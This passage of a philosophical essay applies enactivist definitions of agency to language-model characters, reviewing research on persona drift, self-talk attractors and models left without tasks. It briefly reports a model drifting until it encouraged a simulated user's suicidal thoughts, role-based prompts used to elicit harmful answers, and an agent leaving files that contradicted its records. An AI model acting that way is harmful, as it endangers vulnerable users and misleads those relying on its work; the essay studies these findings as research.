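F is food, W is waste, and the M molecules assemble into a membrane around the reactions. One molecule of A eventually becomes one of C, which combines with one of food to make two of A. If food stops coming in, C accumulates and A runs out. If B produces too little M, the membrane decays faster than the cell can repair it.

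Barandiaran and colleagues call a system of this kind autonomous. Each process in the network depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. These dependencies determine what belongs to the system. The membrane is part of it because it depends on the reactions and also keeps them going, while the food supply is outside it because the reactions need food but don't sustain the supply.

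Autonomy also brings precariousness, because the system falls apart unless its own activity keeps it going. A cell, unlike a rock, has to keep rebuilding itself to persist. Barandiaran and colleagues derive the cell's norms from this precariousness. The protocell's membrane must let food in fast enough to feed the cycle but slowly enough that the cell does not burst, and these limits exist whether or not anyone studies the cell. Because a cell needs material from outside and its surroundings change, it will eventually have to regulate its exchanges with them to survive, which leads to interactional asymmetry.

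Under the full definition, a system is an agent for a particular coupling with its environment if it is autonomous in this sense and alters that coupling in a way that helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the system. Because agency is defined for a particular coupling, the same cell can be an agent when it pumps ions but not when water seeps through its membrane.

Behaviour alone is not sufficient evidence of agency. If a toy submarine that seeks out sugar followed the same path as a bacterium, the two could match exactly by the input-and-output standard of Rosenblueth and colleagues. But the submarine does not fall apart when it misses the sugar, and an observer could learn this only by examining how its parts hold together and what its movements do to keep them together. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore consider attributions of agency based only on behaviour much weaker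 than those based on studying the mechanism.

### How a bacterium finds food

The standard example of such an agent is a bacterium that swims towards food, a behaviour called chemotaxis. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) describes how *Escherichia coli* does it. When its flagella, the filaments that propel it, rotate counter-clockwise, the bacterium runs in a roughly straight line. When they briefly rotate clockwise, it tumbles and ends up facing in a roughly random direction. A chemical pathway in the cell compares the present concentration of an attractant with the recent one. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium keeps running. Otherwise, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. Runs towards higher concentrations therefore last longer, so on average the bacterium moves towards the food.

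The bacterium does this without any information about where the food is. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, it registers only a series of stronger and weaker intensities, and only an observer sees a gradient. By reversing its flagella, the bacterium changes which concentrations it will meet next, which is the change in *p* from the third equation. The food it reaches feeds the metabolism that rebuilds its membrane and flagella, so a bacterium that keeps tumbling in the wrong places runs out of energy.

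The table, however, specifies a bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism, and biologists long believed that chemotaxis in *E. coli* did not. Egbert and colleagues recount that Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* is attracted to some chemicals it cannot metabolise and ignores others that it metabolises extensively. He concluded that extensive metabolism of a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for chemotaxis towards it. Biologists then generally accepted the broader view that metabolism builds the sensors and motors but does not influence their moment-to-moment operation. Later work, however, found that in another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of an attractant abolishes the attraction to that substance alone. Another group also saw *E. coli* swim towards glycerol, which Adler had found it ignores at similar concentrations.

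Egbert and colleagues then simulated a bacterium with no separate sensors. Its metabolism makes a product that speeds up its own production, and the more of this product there is, the more likely the bacterium is to tumble. The bacterium therefore tumbles roughly in place when its metabolism is doing well and runs when it is doing badly. This was enough to bring the bacterium to food. The model is a proof of concept, and Egbert and colleagues did not claim that real bacteria use this exact mechanism.

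The difference between the two kinds of chemotaxis resembles the one between air temperature and the thermometer reading in Powers's test. Adler's bacterium swims toward whatever excites its sensors, even if it is useless as food. The simulated bacterium responds to the effect that food has on it, which is closer to having a norm of its own. Adler's bacterium may still meet the definition, because its swimming usually helps keep it alive, and the wording requires only that. But Barandiaran and colleagues add in a note that a subsystem following a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, acts like an external constraint. They list reflexes among their unsolved problems for the same reason. According to *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2013), some bacteria appear to use both mechanisms, and the metabolism-independent one can detect attractant at levels too low to affect the metabolism. It would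 be odd to say that a bacterium stops being an agent whenever it relies on the more sensitive mechanism.

### Habits as a second kind of self-maintenance

On this account, life is sufficient for agency, at least in conditions that require an organism to regulate its interactions, but it is not necessary. The processes in an autonomous network can be chemical reactions, but Barandiaran and colleagues also mention large-scale patterns of brain activity, loops between sensing and movement, and social habits. Whatever their kind, the processes must sustain one another, and would die out if they didn't.

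Habits are the best developed of these suggestions. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, compare a habit to a footpath across grass. Walking on the path wears away the grass, which leads more people to walk there. Similarly, a habitual behaviour stabilises the mechanism that produces it, and that mechanism makes the behaviour more likely. This account is richer than the behaviourist one, in which a habit is a correlation between a stimulus and a response.

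To see whether such patterns could form by themselves, Egbert and Barandiaran gave a simulated robot a controller with no predefined actions. As the robot moves, the controller records the state of its sensors and motors, how that state is changing, and how much weight to give the record. When the robot returns to a similar state, the stored records push its motors to do much the same as before, and repetition strengthens those records. Under certain conditions, the robot settled into self-maintaining patterns of activity that spanned its controller, body and surroundings.

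A habit, like a cell, is precarious. *Bringing Forth Within* (2020) explains that a habit depends on conditions such as how often the person repeats it and their social and material surroundings. These conditions work like the protocell's limits, because some actions sustain the habit and others let it lapse. The resulting norms need not match those of the body. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* (2019) describes habits as constrained by metabolism but not determined by it. For example, each after-dinner cigarette maintains the habit while harming the smoker.

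Self-maintenance by repetition is not enough for agency, however. The footpath persists because people walk on it, but it is not an agent, since it does nothing to regulate the walkers. Enactivists who want habits to support agency therefore usually appeal to a whole network of habits in an active body. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* (2020) describes how people's existing habits affect which possibilities for action they take up, as when they choose the habitual and comfortable way of doing something over others that would work equally well. Habits therefore plausibly contribute norms to a creature that can already act. It is harder to say whether they could produce an agent without a living body, which matters for language model characters because they have no metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros have since denied that language models themselves are agents.

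### Does agency belong to the system?

In *Situated Agency*, the psychologist Marek McGann (2014) accepts much of the 2009 definition but thinks it implies that agency occurs in situations rather than inside the agent. His reason is that an agent modulates the coupling between itself and its environment. These situations have to contain agents, but they contain other things as well.

McGann's main disagreement concerns norms. Whether a tailor cuts cloth well depends on the fabric, the tools, the customs of her trade and what will be in fashion in a few months, so the standard isn't entirely in her head. McGann also draws on the psychologist Roger Barker, who set up a research station in a small American town to observe everyday behaviour. Barker found that he could predict some aspects of children's behaviour better from whether they were in a drugstore, an arithmetic class or a basketball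 game than from what he knew about them individually. McGann concludes that human agents grow into a field of norms that existed before them.

This describes tailors well but is weaker as an objection to the definition. The tailor is already an agent by anyone's standard, and Barandiaran and colleagues had allowed that norms can originate in society as long as an individual takes them on. McGann's examples show that, for most human actions, no one can separate the agent's own norms from everybody else's, so the condition is harder to apply to people than to bacteria. But they don't show that a system with no norms of its own could become an agent by being in the right surroundings.

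McGann also considers whether agency is only a useful way of describing things, as in Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, where we treat something as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict it. He grants that what observers notice depends on their interests and that several descriptions of one action may be reasonable. But he denies that every description is acceptable, because the relevant norms limit which ones make sense. He keeps the three conditions, perhaps in revised form, as principles for choosing between descriptions. He also suggests that some institutions may be agents, if they use their members' behaviour to sustain themselves.

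The 2009 paper is more exposed to this worry than its opening argument suggests. The individuality condition was supposed to make agency independent of the observer. Yet Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what counts as a condition of the interaction (*p*) and what counts as an ordinary variable, and interactional asymmetry depends on that distinction. Two scientists could describe the same bacterium with different equations, and the bacterium would change *p* in only one of the descriptions.

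In a 2025 paper, Barandiaran defends the realist side without discussing McGann. He keeps the three conditions but renames interactional asymmetry "causal asymmetry". The paper also covers systems that nearly qualify. A tornado maintains its own pattern as long as energy flows through it, and it changes its surroundings, but it can do nothing to survive when the weather changes. The same is true of Bénard cells, the regular rolling currents that form in a thin layer of liquid heated from below. On this view, agency begins when a system with differentiated parts can control some of the conditions it depends on, as a protocell does by regulating what crosses its membrane.

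Barandiaran uses the example of a flour sieve to argue that agency is more than a convenient description. To explain which particles get through, we need to know the size of the holes, and knowing the position of every particle would add very little. The organisation of an organism as a whole similarly explains which of many small fluctuations grow into an action, but it also produces the parts it selects among. The example makes a good case that organisation is a real part of the explanation. It gives less support to the claim about normativity, since a sieve has a structure but no goals, and that claim still rests on precariousness.

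In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues wrote that an ideal definition of agency would let a researcher take a model with unlabeled variables and find, almost automatically, where the system ends, which norms it has to meet and whether it is acting as an agent. The 2025 restatement does not provide such a procedure.

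## Individuality: does a character maintain its own boundary?

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024; journal version 2025) is the most direct application of the three conditions to language models. It concludes that ChatGPT is not an agent, and individuality is the first condition it fails. ChatGPT neither produces nor sustains itself, because people build it, keep it running and decide what environment it works in.

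Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say which part of ChatGPT would count as the system. They consider the input, the transformer network and the hardware. The input is text converted into a matrix of numbers, and the network is a fixed series of operations on that matrix. The hardware does not depend on what it computes, or on whether it computes anything. None of these makes or repairs itself, and a conversation does not change the network's weights.

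This list omits the character, and part of the argument does not apply to it. A character's words enter the context and affect what it says next, so its activity does change it. Barandiaran and Almendros also accept that habits can sustain an identity without metabolism, as when someone remains a philosopher partly by struggling to write philosophy. A character might conceivably be an individual of this kind. To find out, we can ask what separates it from other speakers, what ends it, and what brings it back after a disturbance.

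### What separates a character from other speakers

In a chat, a program inserts markers at the start and end of each turn to separate the assistant's words from the user's. A developer chose these markers, so they are the kind of boundary an observer draws. The network can also continue writing past them. In the coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues, the Assistant's preference affected even the user's turn.

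Dispositions can also pass from one speaker to another. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. First, each model debated a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style, and found that each model's final replies fell in a region of their own. They then paired different models and measured how far each moved towards its partner's region:

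pull = (*m* − *s*) · (*p* − *s*) ÷ |*p* − *s*|²

Here *s* is where the model ends up when paired with a copy of itself, *p* is where its partner ends up when paired with a copy of itself, and *m* is where the model ends up when paired with that partner. If these were points on a line, with *s* at 0, *p* at 10 and *m* at 4, the pull would be 0.4. A model unaffected by its partner has a pull of 0.

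Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull (0.266) and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest (0.665), although GPT-4.1 nano appears in only one of the 17 pairs that Ko and Geiping list. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Models also moved a considerable distance in directions that led towards neither region, so they did not simply meet in the middle.

Some characters evidently keep their own manner better than others do when interacting with other speakers. This resistance is a kind of boundary, but resistance alone does not show that a system is maintaining itself, since a boulder also resists change. A strong pull toward other speakers' manner does not rule out individuality either, since people often pick up each other's phrases.

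### What ends a character

A character in a paused conversation does not decay the way a cell does when it stops working. If the user returns after a month, the program can load the same text, and the same network will continue it with the same probabilities. A character usually ends because of something outside it, such as the user closing the thread, the company withdrawing the network, or the story moving to a scene without that character.

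Characters can also weaken while the conversation continues. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models playing eight characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues, the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and added test questions there.

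The replies became less faithful to the character in both kinds of dialogue, and more so when the user wanted help. Answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's profile and towards that of the same model without an assigned character. The character's description had less effect even though it stayed at the start of the context and every dialogue fitted well within the model's context window. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may keep to a character better, as newer models kept to their goals better in the goal drift experiments.

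The interviews probably preserved the character better because repeated questions about being a vampire, for example, make the network more likely to keep writing as one. But when the test questions concerned the character's own background or expertise, the answers got worse in both kinds of dialogue, with no significant difference between the two.

### What brings the assistant back

If other characters fade into the default assistant, the assistant may seem to be the one that maintains itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined how firmly three open models stay in the assistant character. They had each model answer 240 questions in its default manner and in 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Earlier work had found that individual traits correspond to directions among these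 numbers. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the default assistant to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on this axis indicates how assistant-like the character is at that moment.

They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model playing the user. The assistant stayed close to its usual position when the user wanted help with code or writing. It drifted far from that position when the user discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI, although nobody had instructed it to play another character. In one case with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

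Individuality depends partly on what determines the assistant's position on the axis. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% in how far that reply moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. If so, an assistant that has drifted may return simply because the user asks about code. But the figures may overstate the influence of individual messages, because a message also reflects the kind of conversation it belongs to, and some kinds produced far more drift than others.

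Training appears to have established the usual position. Part of the axis existed before post-training. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations of networks trained only on prediction towards the assistant's end, the networks wrote more often as supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants. Post-training then moved the models towards this region, but Lu and colleagues write that it "only loosely tethers them to it".

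They also developed a way for an operator to tether the assistant more firmly, called activation capping. At several layers of the network, a program replaces the activation *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

where *v* is the direction of the axis, which we can take to have length 1, and *τ* is a threshold near the assistant's typical position. Suppose that the threshold is 5 and the current position is 3. The difference is −2, so the program adds 2 units in the direction of the assistant and the position returns to 5. If the position is already above 5, the program changes nothing. Lu and colleagues tested this on prompts that use a role to elicit harmful answers. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, it reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

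Capping is close to textbook negative feedback, but the operator supplies the feedback, not the character. For the character to correct its own drift, something it said, such as a reminder of who it is, would have to make its later replies more like its earlier ones. An experimenter could test this by deleting such reminders from the context and seeing whether the character drifts further.

### Models left talking to each other

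A character's own tendencies might be easier to see when no user chooses the topics. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes 200 conversations in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely for 30 turns. Nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness, and the word appeared about 96 times per transcript on average. They often moved on to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual language, emoji and descriptions of silence. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a first-hand account of similar experiments, a researcher recalls that basically all the conversations followed this course.

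Anthropic calls the result a "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it emerged without intentional training for it. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points and then stay in. Claude also entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety evaluations, where it had a specific task or role. Ko and Geiping's models likewise returned to their own regions on repeated runs and from different topics, whether or not they had sides to defend.

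Later versions of Claude seem to reach different end states when they talk to themselves. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's tests, lists performativity as the most common topic for Claude Opus 4.6 and the conversation itself as the most common for Claude Haiku 4.5. According to *Section 7* of the same notes, 55% of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations with itself ended in "coherent meta-loops". If the notes are accurate, retraining can change the end state even when the character keeps its name.

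Stable end states are only weak evidence of self-maintenance. A marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl because of the bowl's shape, and training probably accounts for the stability here in a similar way. The end state also does little to preserve the character. In the late turns that Anthropic published, the two copies of Claude send each other much the same symbols, and neither sounds like an assistant at work. When Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma far from the assistant's position, those models also became mystical and poetic, although Claude may work differently.

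The blissful conversations lasted 30 turns because the experimenters' program kept requesting another turn. When the models could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, typically before they reached the spiritual stage.

### Is there a persisting character at all?

These experiments assume that a single character is present throughout a conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that this continuous presence is an illusion. In passages quoted in *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026), he points out that each step in a conversation is a separate event, connected to the others only by the written record of the conversation. Successive steps may run in different data centres, such as ones in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas. Many networks also contain several sub-networks, which may handle different queries.

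Birch compares this to a clinic where the patient sees a different doctor at each appointment. If a doctor offered to write detailed transcripts so that the next doctor would count as the same person, the patient would reply that a transcript does not provide that kind of continuity.

Keeling and Street respond that the two doctors differ in ways that two copies of a network do not. Given the same text, both copies continue it with the same probabilities. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions, the patient would have much less reason to object. Keeling and Street concede that this response does not apply to a service that sends easy questions to a small model and difficult ones to a larger model.

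Keeling and Street's main response is that Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. They think the user and the network produce it together, a process they call co-simulation. Their example is a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Each player has a model of both characters and revises it when a character surprises them. Roberta can develop the queen, but not arbitrarily, because Callum's expectations have what Keeling and Street call a "policing function". They think the queen would survive if Roberta left and a network took over with a transcript and the queen's character sheet. In the same way, the assistant can survive a change of data centre or even of network.

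Keeling and Street use Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern to argue that such characters are real. By this criterion, a pattern exists in data if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every detail. Nobody could predict the game from the players' neurons, but Callum can predict much of it from the queen's desire for order at court. Roberta's own desires would be a poor guide, since she may be kind. Keeling and Street conclude that the queen has beliefs and desires distinct from Roberta's, and that assistants have them too. They take no position on whether the queen or assistants are conscious.

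They also have to explain why this doesn't turn everything people talk to into a mind. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man befriends a volleyball called Wilson, but the volleyball cannot surprise him, because he invents its side of every conversation. A printed novel cannot respond to its reader. A network, however, can refuse a request or take the story somewhere the user did not expect.

This distinguishes a chat from a volleyball, but it does not establish that the queen has desires of her own. Callum could make the same predictions by assuming that Roberta intends to play someone who wants order at court. Keeling and Street would need to show why their description is better than this one. Whether a character survives a change of network is also partly an empirical question, since the models that Menon and colleagues tested differed in whether they continued a predecessor's drift.

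The location of the computers matters little for individuality. Cells constantly replace their molecules but remain the same cells because their organisation persists. Birch's point about the transcript is a stronger objection, because a cell's organisation drives the replacement of its molecules, while a transcript does nothing until a program feeds it to a network.

### Why a real pattern may lack a boundary of its own

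A character could be real in Keeling and Street's sense and still fail the individuality condition, which requires a thing to keep itself going. Dennett's criterion for real patterns tests whether a description is efficient. A footpath across grass meets that criterion, because knowing about it helps us predict where people will walk, but it fails the individuality condition because the walkers maintain it.

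If anything, co-simulation makes it harder for the character to maintain its own boundary. On Keeling and Street's account, the user's expectations and the network's model of the character sustain it from outside. Barandiaran and Almendros describe much the same arrangement but reach the opposite conclusion. They call the character in a chat a "phantom". The replies do come from outside the user, but the user helps create the impression that somebody is there.

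An enactivist could try to defend the claim that there is a boundary by drawing it around the whole exchange. De Jaegher and Froese (2009), in *On the Role of Social Interaction in Individual Agency*, hold that an interaction can itself become autonomous. For this to happen, the participants' acts of coordination must depend on one another to continue and together form a recognisable unit. They also accept non-biological identities. For example, a person about to lose her job may lose her identity as an employee without any immediate effect on her metabolism.

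A conversation has some of these features. Each reply prompts another, and speakers can repair misunderstandings and carry on. But if the exchange is the individual, the user is part of it and the character is at most another part. De Jaegher and Froese also assume that the participants are autonomous individuals, so on their account a conversation cannot give the character the autonomy it lacks.

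### The keeper's boundary in the four versions

In version A, the keeper is distinct from the surroundings only within the story. Keeling and Street suggest that Frodo, in *The Lord of the Rings*, may have had a mind while Tolkien was still writing him, because Tolkien's imagination could still respond to events. While the network is generating the story, the keeper in version A is more like Frodo as Tolkien was writing him than Frodo in the printed book. But only the network maintains the keeper's boundary, and the keeper disappears when the scene changes.

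Version B adds a user who can hold the keeper to the role. If the keeper starts to talk like a poet, the user can complain, and the network will probably return to greenhouse matters. This may make the character steadier, but the user is partly responsible for that.

Version C has no user to complain if the keeper's personality changes. Setting a heater every hour is the kind of bounded task that kept Lu and colleagues' models close to the default assistant. Over hundreds of hours, the keeper's personality might fade into that default, as HAL's and Lestat's did, while the greenhouse stayed at 20 degrees. The temperature loop can outlast the character, so a system that passes the feedback test may contain no individual keeper.

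Version D comes closest to self-maintenance. The file of notes leads the network to voice the keeper, and the keeper's edits determine what the file contains an hour later. The keeper does not make the network or the program, but a cell does not make its food either and still counts as an individual. Someone could likewise treat the network as part of the keeper's surroundings.

A more serious objection is that the keeper's description in the notes, unlike the protocell's membrane, lasts even if the keeper never renews it. The keeper can change who it is but doesn't have to do anything to remain who it is, and a careless edit is a greater danger to it than no edit. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that some systems built from language models partly escape their reactive nature by "rewriting the landscape they roll through", but they deny that this is enough for agency without individuality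 and norms.

They compare GPT to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. The comparison fits version D particularly well, except that Leonard would survive losing his notes. Without the file, the keeper would survive only to the extent that the network could reconstruct it from the earlier readings and replies.

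We could make version D more like a cell by having the program delete a random line of the description every day. The keeper would then persist only if it noticed and filled the gaps, perhaps by inferring the missing lines from earlier settings. An experimenter would have to repeat the test with other characters, because a network might repair any damaged description, whichever character it described. If a careful keeper restored its description and a careless one let it disappear, the repair would depend on the character as well as on the network's training. Barandiaran and colleagues could still object that the description decays only because an operator wrote a rule to delete it, whereas a membrane decays without such a rule.

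## Interactional asymmetry: who drives the exchange?

A character that depends on a network and a program for its boundary might still drive an exchange, though this seems unlikely in an ordinary chat, where the user writes first, picks the topic and decides when to stop. The order of turns is weak evidence, however, because a doctor usually lets the patient speak first and still runs the consultation. The condition of interactional asymmetry concerns whether a system changes the terms on which it interacts. Barandiaran and colleagues arrived at it after rejecting two simpler ways to identify the source of an action.

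One way to decide which side drives the exchange was to ask which side supplies the energy. This gives the wrong result for the gliding bird, because the wind supplies far more energy than the bird does. A defender could answer that the bird supplies the energy for the small wing movement that determines its course. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that this answer relies on a different idea of cause, since it singles out the wing movement for what it controls. This difference matters for the greenhouse keeper, whose heat comes from the electricity grid. An energy criterion would disqualify the keeper, but under a control criterion we have to look at who determines the heater's settings.

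The other approach was to test statistically whose changes come first. The usual methods assume that an interaction's statistics stay constant over time and that the interaction is only weakly non-linear, but both assumptions may be false for living things. A researcher would also need a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls to detect the split-second difference between diving and slipping.

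Such statistics would often show the user having more influence over a conversation than the character. In the experiments on the Assistant Axis, for example, the user's latest message accounted for more than half of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was. But gravity also accounts for most of the movement in a dive, which can still be an agent's action. Similarly, a keeper who persuades the user to report every ten minutes on frosty nights has changed the exchange, even if the reports then determine almost everything the keeper writes.

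### The coupling equations

In full, Barandiaran and colleagues' equations are:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q

Applied to the diver and to version D of the keeper, whose notes contain an editable target temperature, the symbols mean the following:

| Symbol | Meaning | Diver | Keeper in version D |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | State of the system | Posture and muscles | The text in the context |
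| E | State of the surroundings | Ground, air and water | Air temperature and plants |
| F, G | Rules by which S and E change | Mechanics of the body and its surroundings | How the text grows, and how the air warms and cools |
| Q | All the conditions on the coupling, including internal ones | Footing, gravity, height of the cliff | Target, hourly schedule, heater power, insulation |
| p | The conditions that the system changes | Footing | Target |
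| H | How the system's state changes p | The jump | The edit to the notes |
| T | The interval in which H applies | Take-off | The hour of the edit |

The keeper acts once an hour, so hourly changes replace the continuous rates dS/dt and dE/dt. Suppose again that the keeper corrects half of the error each hour. With a target of 20 and a reading of 16, the keeper adds 2 degrees. If the keeper then edits the target to 18, Δp is −2, and the keeper adds only 1 degree when the next reading is 16. The keeper has changed how the same air temperature affects it.

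The subscripts Q and T limit the claim. The diver's leg movements would only produce a hop on flat ground, and the keeper's edit would not affect the air if the heater were unplugged. The surroundings can also change p by accident, such as when a cliff edge crumbles or a user rewrites the notes. One edit in a thousand hours would not be enough either, because the modulation must be systematic.

Version C is harder to classify because its target is fixed and the keeper only sets the heater. If a modeller treats the heater setting as an ordinary output, the keeper influences the air but never changes p. If the modeller instead treats the setting as a condition on how the air warms over the next hour, both the keeper and a thermostat change p all the time.

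In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* (2018), Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia objected that the 2009 definition depends on the modeller. It first separates the agent from its surroundings, then has the agent adjust conditions that somebody chose in advance. They preferred to calculate the boundary between the two from the system's causal structure and see whether it moves.

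Their model has three on-off units, a sensor, a motor and an environment, which influence one another in a loop. The motor also feeds back to the sensor. For each state, they calculated the integrated information Φ, a measure of how much a group's causal power would suffer if someone cut the group in two. With strong feedback from motor to sensor, the sensor and motor form the most integrated group. With weak feedback, the most integrated group includes the environment. In between, the boundary moves back and forth. Aguilera and colleagues interpret this as an agent opening and closing its loop with the environment, and they propose the measure

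A = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|

where ΔΦ is the Φ of the sensor and motor minus the Φ of all three units, and the angle brackets stand for an average over time. If ΔΦ is always 0.2, the two terms cancel and A is 0. If it alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, A is 0.2.

This is attractive for characters because nobody would have to decide beforehand where the character ends. However, the calculation compares ways of dividing the system, which is feasible for three units but not for a network with billions of weights. A also measures only the boundary's movement, not control over it.

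### Is a language model merely reactive?

Barandiaran and Almendros judge ChatGPT less harshly on this condition than on the other two. Their main complaint is that it is reactive. It has no internal state between inputs, a prompt starts it, and the prompt and the weights then determine what it does, apart from chance. They qualify this because each output becomes part of the next input. A plan that the system itself has written will change how it responds to later events.

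Barandiaran and Almendros list several things developers have added that strengthen this effect: external memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools, and interaction with other models. A written plan or a summary of earlier text affects how the system responds later, whereas a search tool lets the system obtain an input that nobody sent it. Search therefore resembles the bacterium's swimming, which determines what the cell meets next.

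Barandiaran and Almendros's argument has two weaknesses when applied to characters. First, the network lacks an internal state, but the character's state is in the context, which persists and grows. Second, they argue that ChatGPT lacks asymmetry partly because it has no norms of its own to guide the interaction. On the 2009 account, however, the Parkinson's tremor has asymmetry without serving any norm. If asymmetry requires a norm, the tremor lacks it too, and the asymmetry and normativity conditions are no longer separate.

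Reacting to inputs doesn't rule out agency either, since a bacterium does little else and can still count as a minimal agent. The stronger argument against agency is about who starts and sustains the activity, which researchers can test by giving a model tools but no task.

### What models do without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models in cycles. As soon as a model finished a response, a program started it again with that response as input. The models could store notes in persistent memory and send messages to a human operator, who could reply but not write first. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

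The models were active in all 18 runs. They carried out projects in seven, ran experiments on their own thinking in four, and wrote philosophy about their own nature in seven. In one of the projects, OpenAI's o3 designed a search algorithm based on ant colonies, with an added repellent signal, and wrote a simulation that it could not run. It then found four bugs by working through the code. In one of the experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs were projects and all the Claude Opus 4.1 runs were philosophy, while Grok 4 produced one run of each kind.

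The link to the operator is a clear example of p because it stayed closed until the model opened it. On average, o3 opened it 0.7 times per run and Claude Sonnet 4 opened it 8.3 times. But the system prompt told the models that all activity must originate from them and that they had to choose proactively what to explore, so a model that acted on its own initiative was still following an instruction. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and architecture. None of the models asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of the session, although ten cycles with so few tools gave them little opportunity.

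A larger study found much less activity. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten models access to a folder of records from an invented public service, such as a hospital planning its ward cover or a city allocating a budget. Only the model could change the folder, so a file that appeared at turn 30 could not be a response to something that arrived at turn 29. This makes it much easier to tell who caused what. The 2,400 runs lasted up to 50 turns each. Three of the four prompts set no task (one was "Do what you want."), and the fourth asked for a short summary of the files.

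| | No task | Explicit task |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that read the records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Runs that produced a file or a self-chosen task | 18.7% | 86.0% |

Without a task, 80.3% of the runs reached the turn or time limit without writing a file, and much of the activity was rereading the same files. In 32.4% of the runs, the model stated that it needed an instruction. The models had no way to contact a user, so the study recorded inaction where a model would otherwise have asked for instructions.

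The models varied widely around this average. Without a task, Gemma-3-12B never produced anything, while Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its runs, though in more than half of them it wrote only boilerplate. Most of the ten models were small or well behind the frontier. A later test used a vaguer instruction, to look at the files and see what needed doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the pending problems in 87% of its runs, compared with 3.1% for nine of the original models. Stronger models evidently need less prompting to take the initiative, but Claude's work was not reliably accurate, since in 35% of its runs it left a file that contradicted the records.

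Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's study, it kept going for all ten cycles in every run. In Kozachek and Srivastava's study, it typically read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped, and it produced something in only 32.2% of its runs without a task. The studies used different prompts, but Kozachek and Srivastava's models also had an action for finishing, whereas Szeider's program always started another cycle. At least some of the persistence in Szeider's runs therefore came from the program. The same was true when copies of Claude kept talking for 30 turns but stopped after about seven once they could leave.

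Training may also explain some of the idleness. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes placing models in three environments for 100 steps without a task. The open-source models explored little, and reinforcement learning on tasks could make a model explore less. If so, a character's passivity may reflect what developers rewarded more than what such characters can do.

The closest experiment to version D is *Is this machine playing?* (2026), in which 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours alone on a simulated island. Every hour a program reset the session and the island but kept the agent's notes, memories and programs. The copies began in identical conditions and took up various activities that nobody had assigned. They also began with a file describing their disposition, so the experimenters ran five more agents without that file and with a shorter prompt. Version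 D needs the same control, because a keeper whose description mentions curiosity may experiment with the heater only because of that description.

In all these systems, even those that developers call autonomous, somebody else decided when the model would run. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports an overnight session in which an agent inspected and maintained a computer without an explicit task. A program started the session after detecting that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes, and the agent chose its tasks from built-in routines within a policy that its developers had set.

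The keeper in versions C and D is in the same position, since it runs every hour because the program has a clock. An experimenter could give the keeper control of the clock and see whether it checks more often on frosty nights and less often in mild weather. If it did so repeatedly, and a keeper with a different description did not, there would be good reason to say that the character was modulating the coupling. The normativity condition covers whether the aim behind this would be the keeper's own.

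### Empowerment

Equation 3 says what counts as modulation but supplies no scale for it. Information theory offers one for a related property, how much a system could affect what it later senses. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define this as

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *O*)

where *A* is the system's action and *O* is what it senses afterwards. The mutual information *I* is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later reading. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions, so empowerment describes what a system could do, whatever it actually does.

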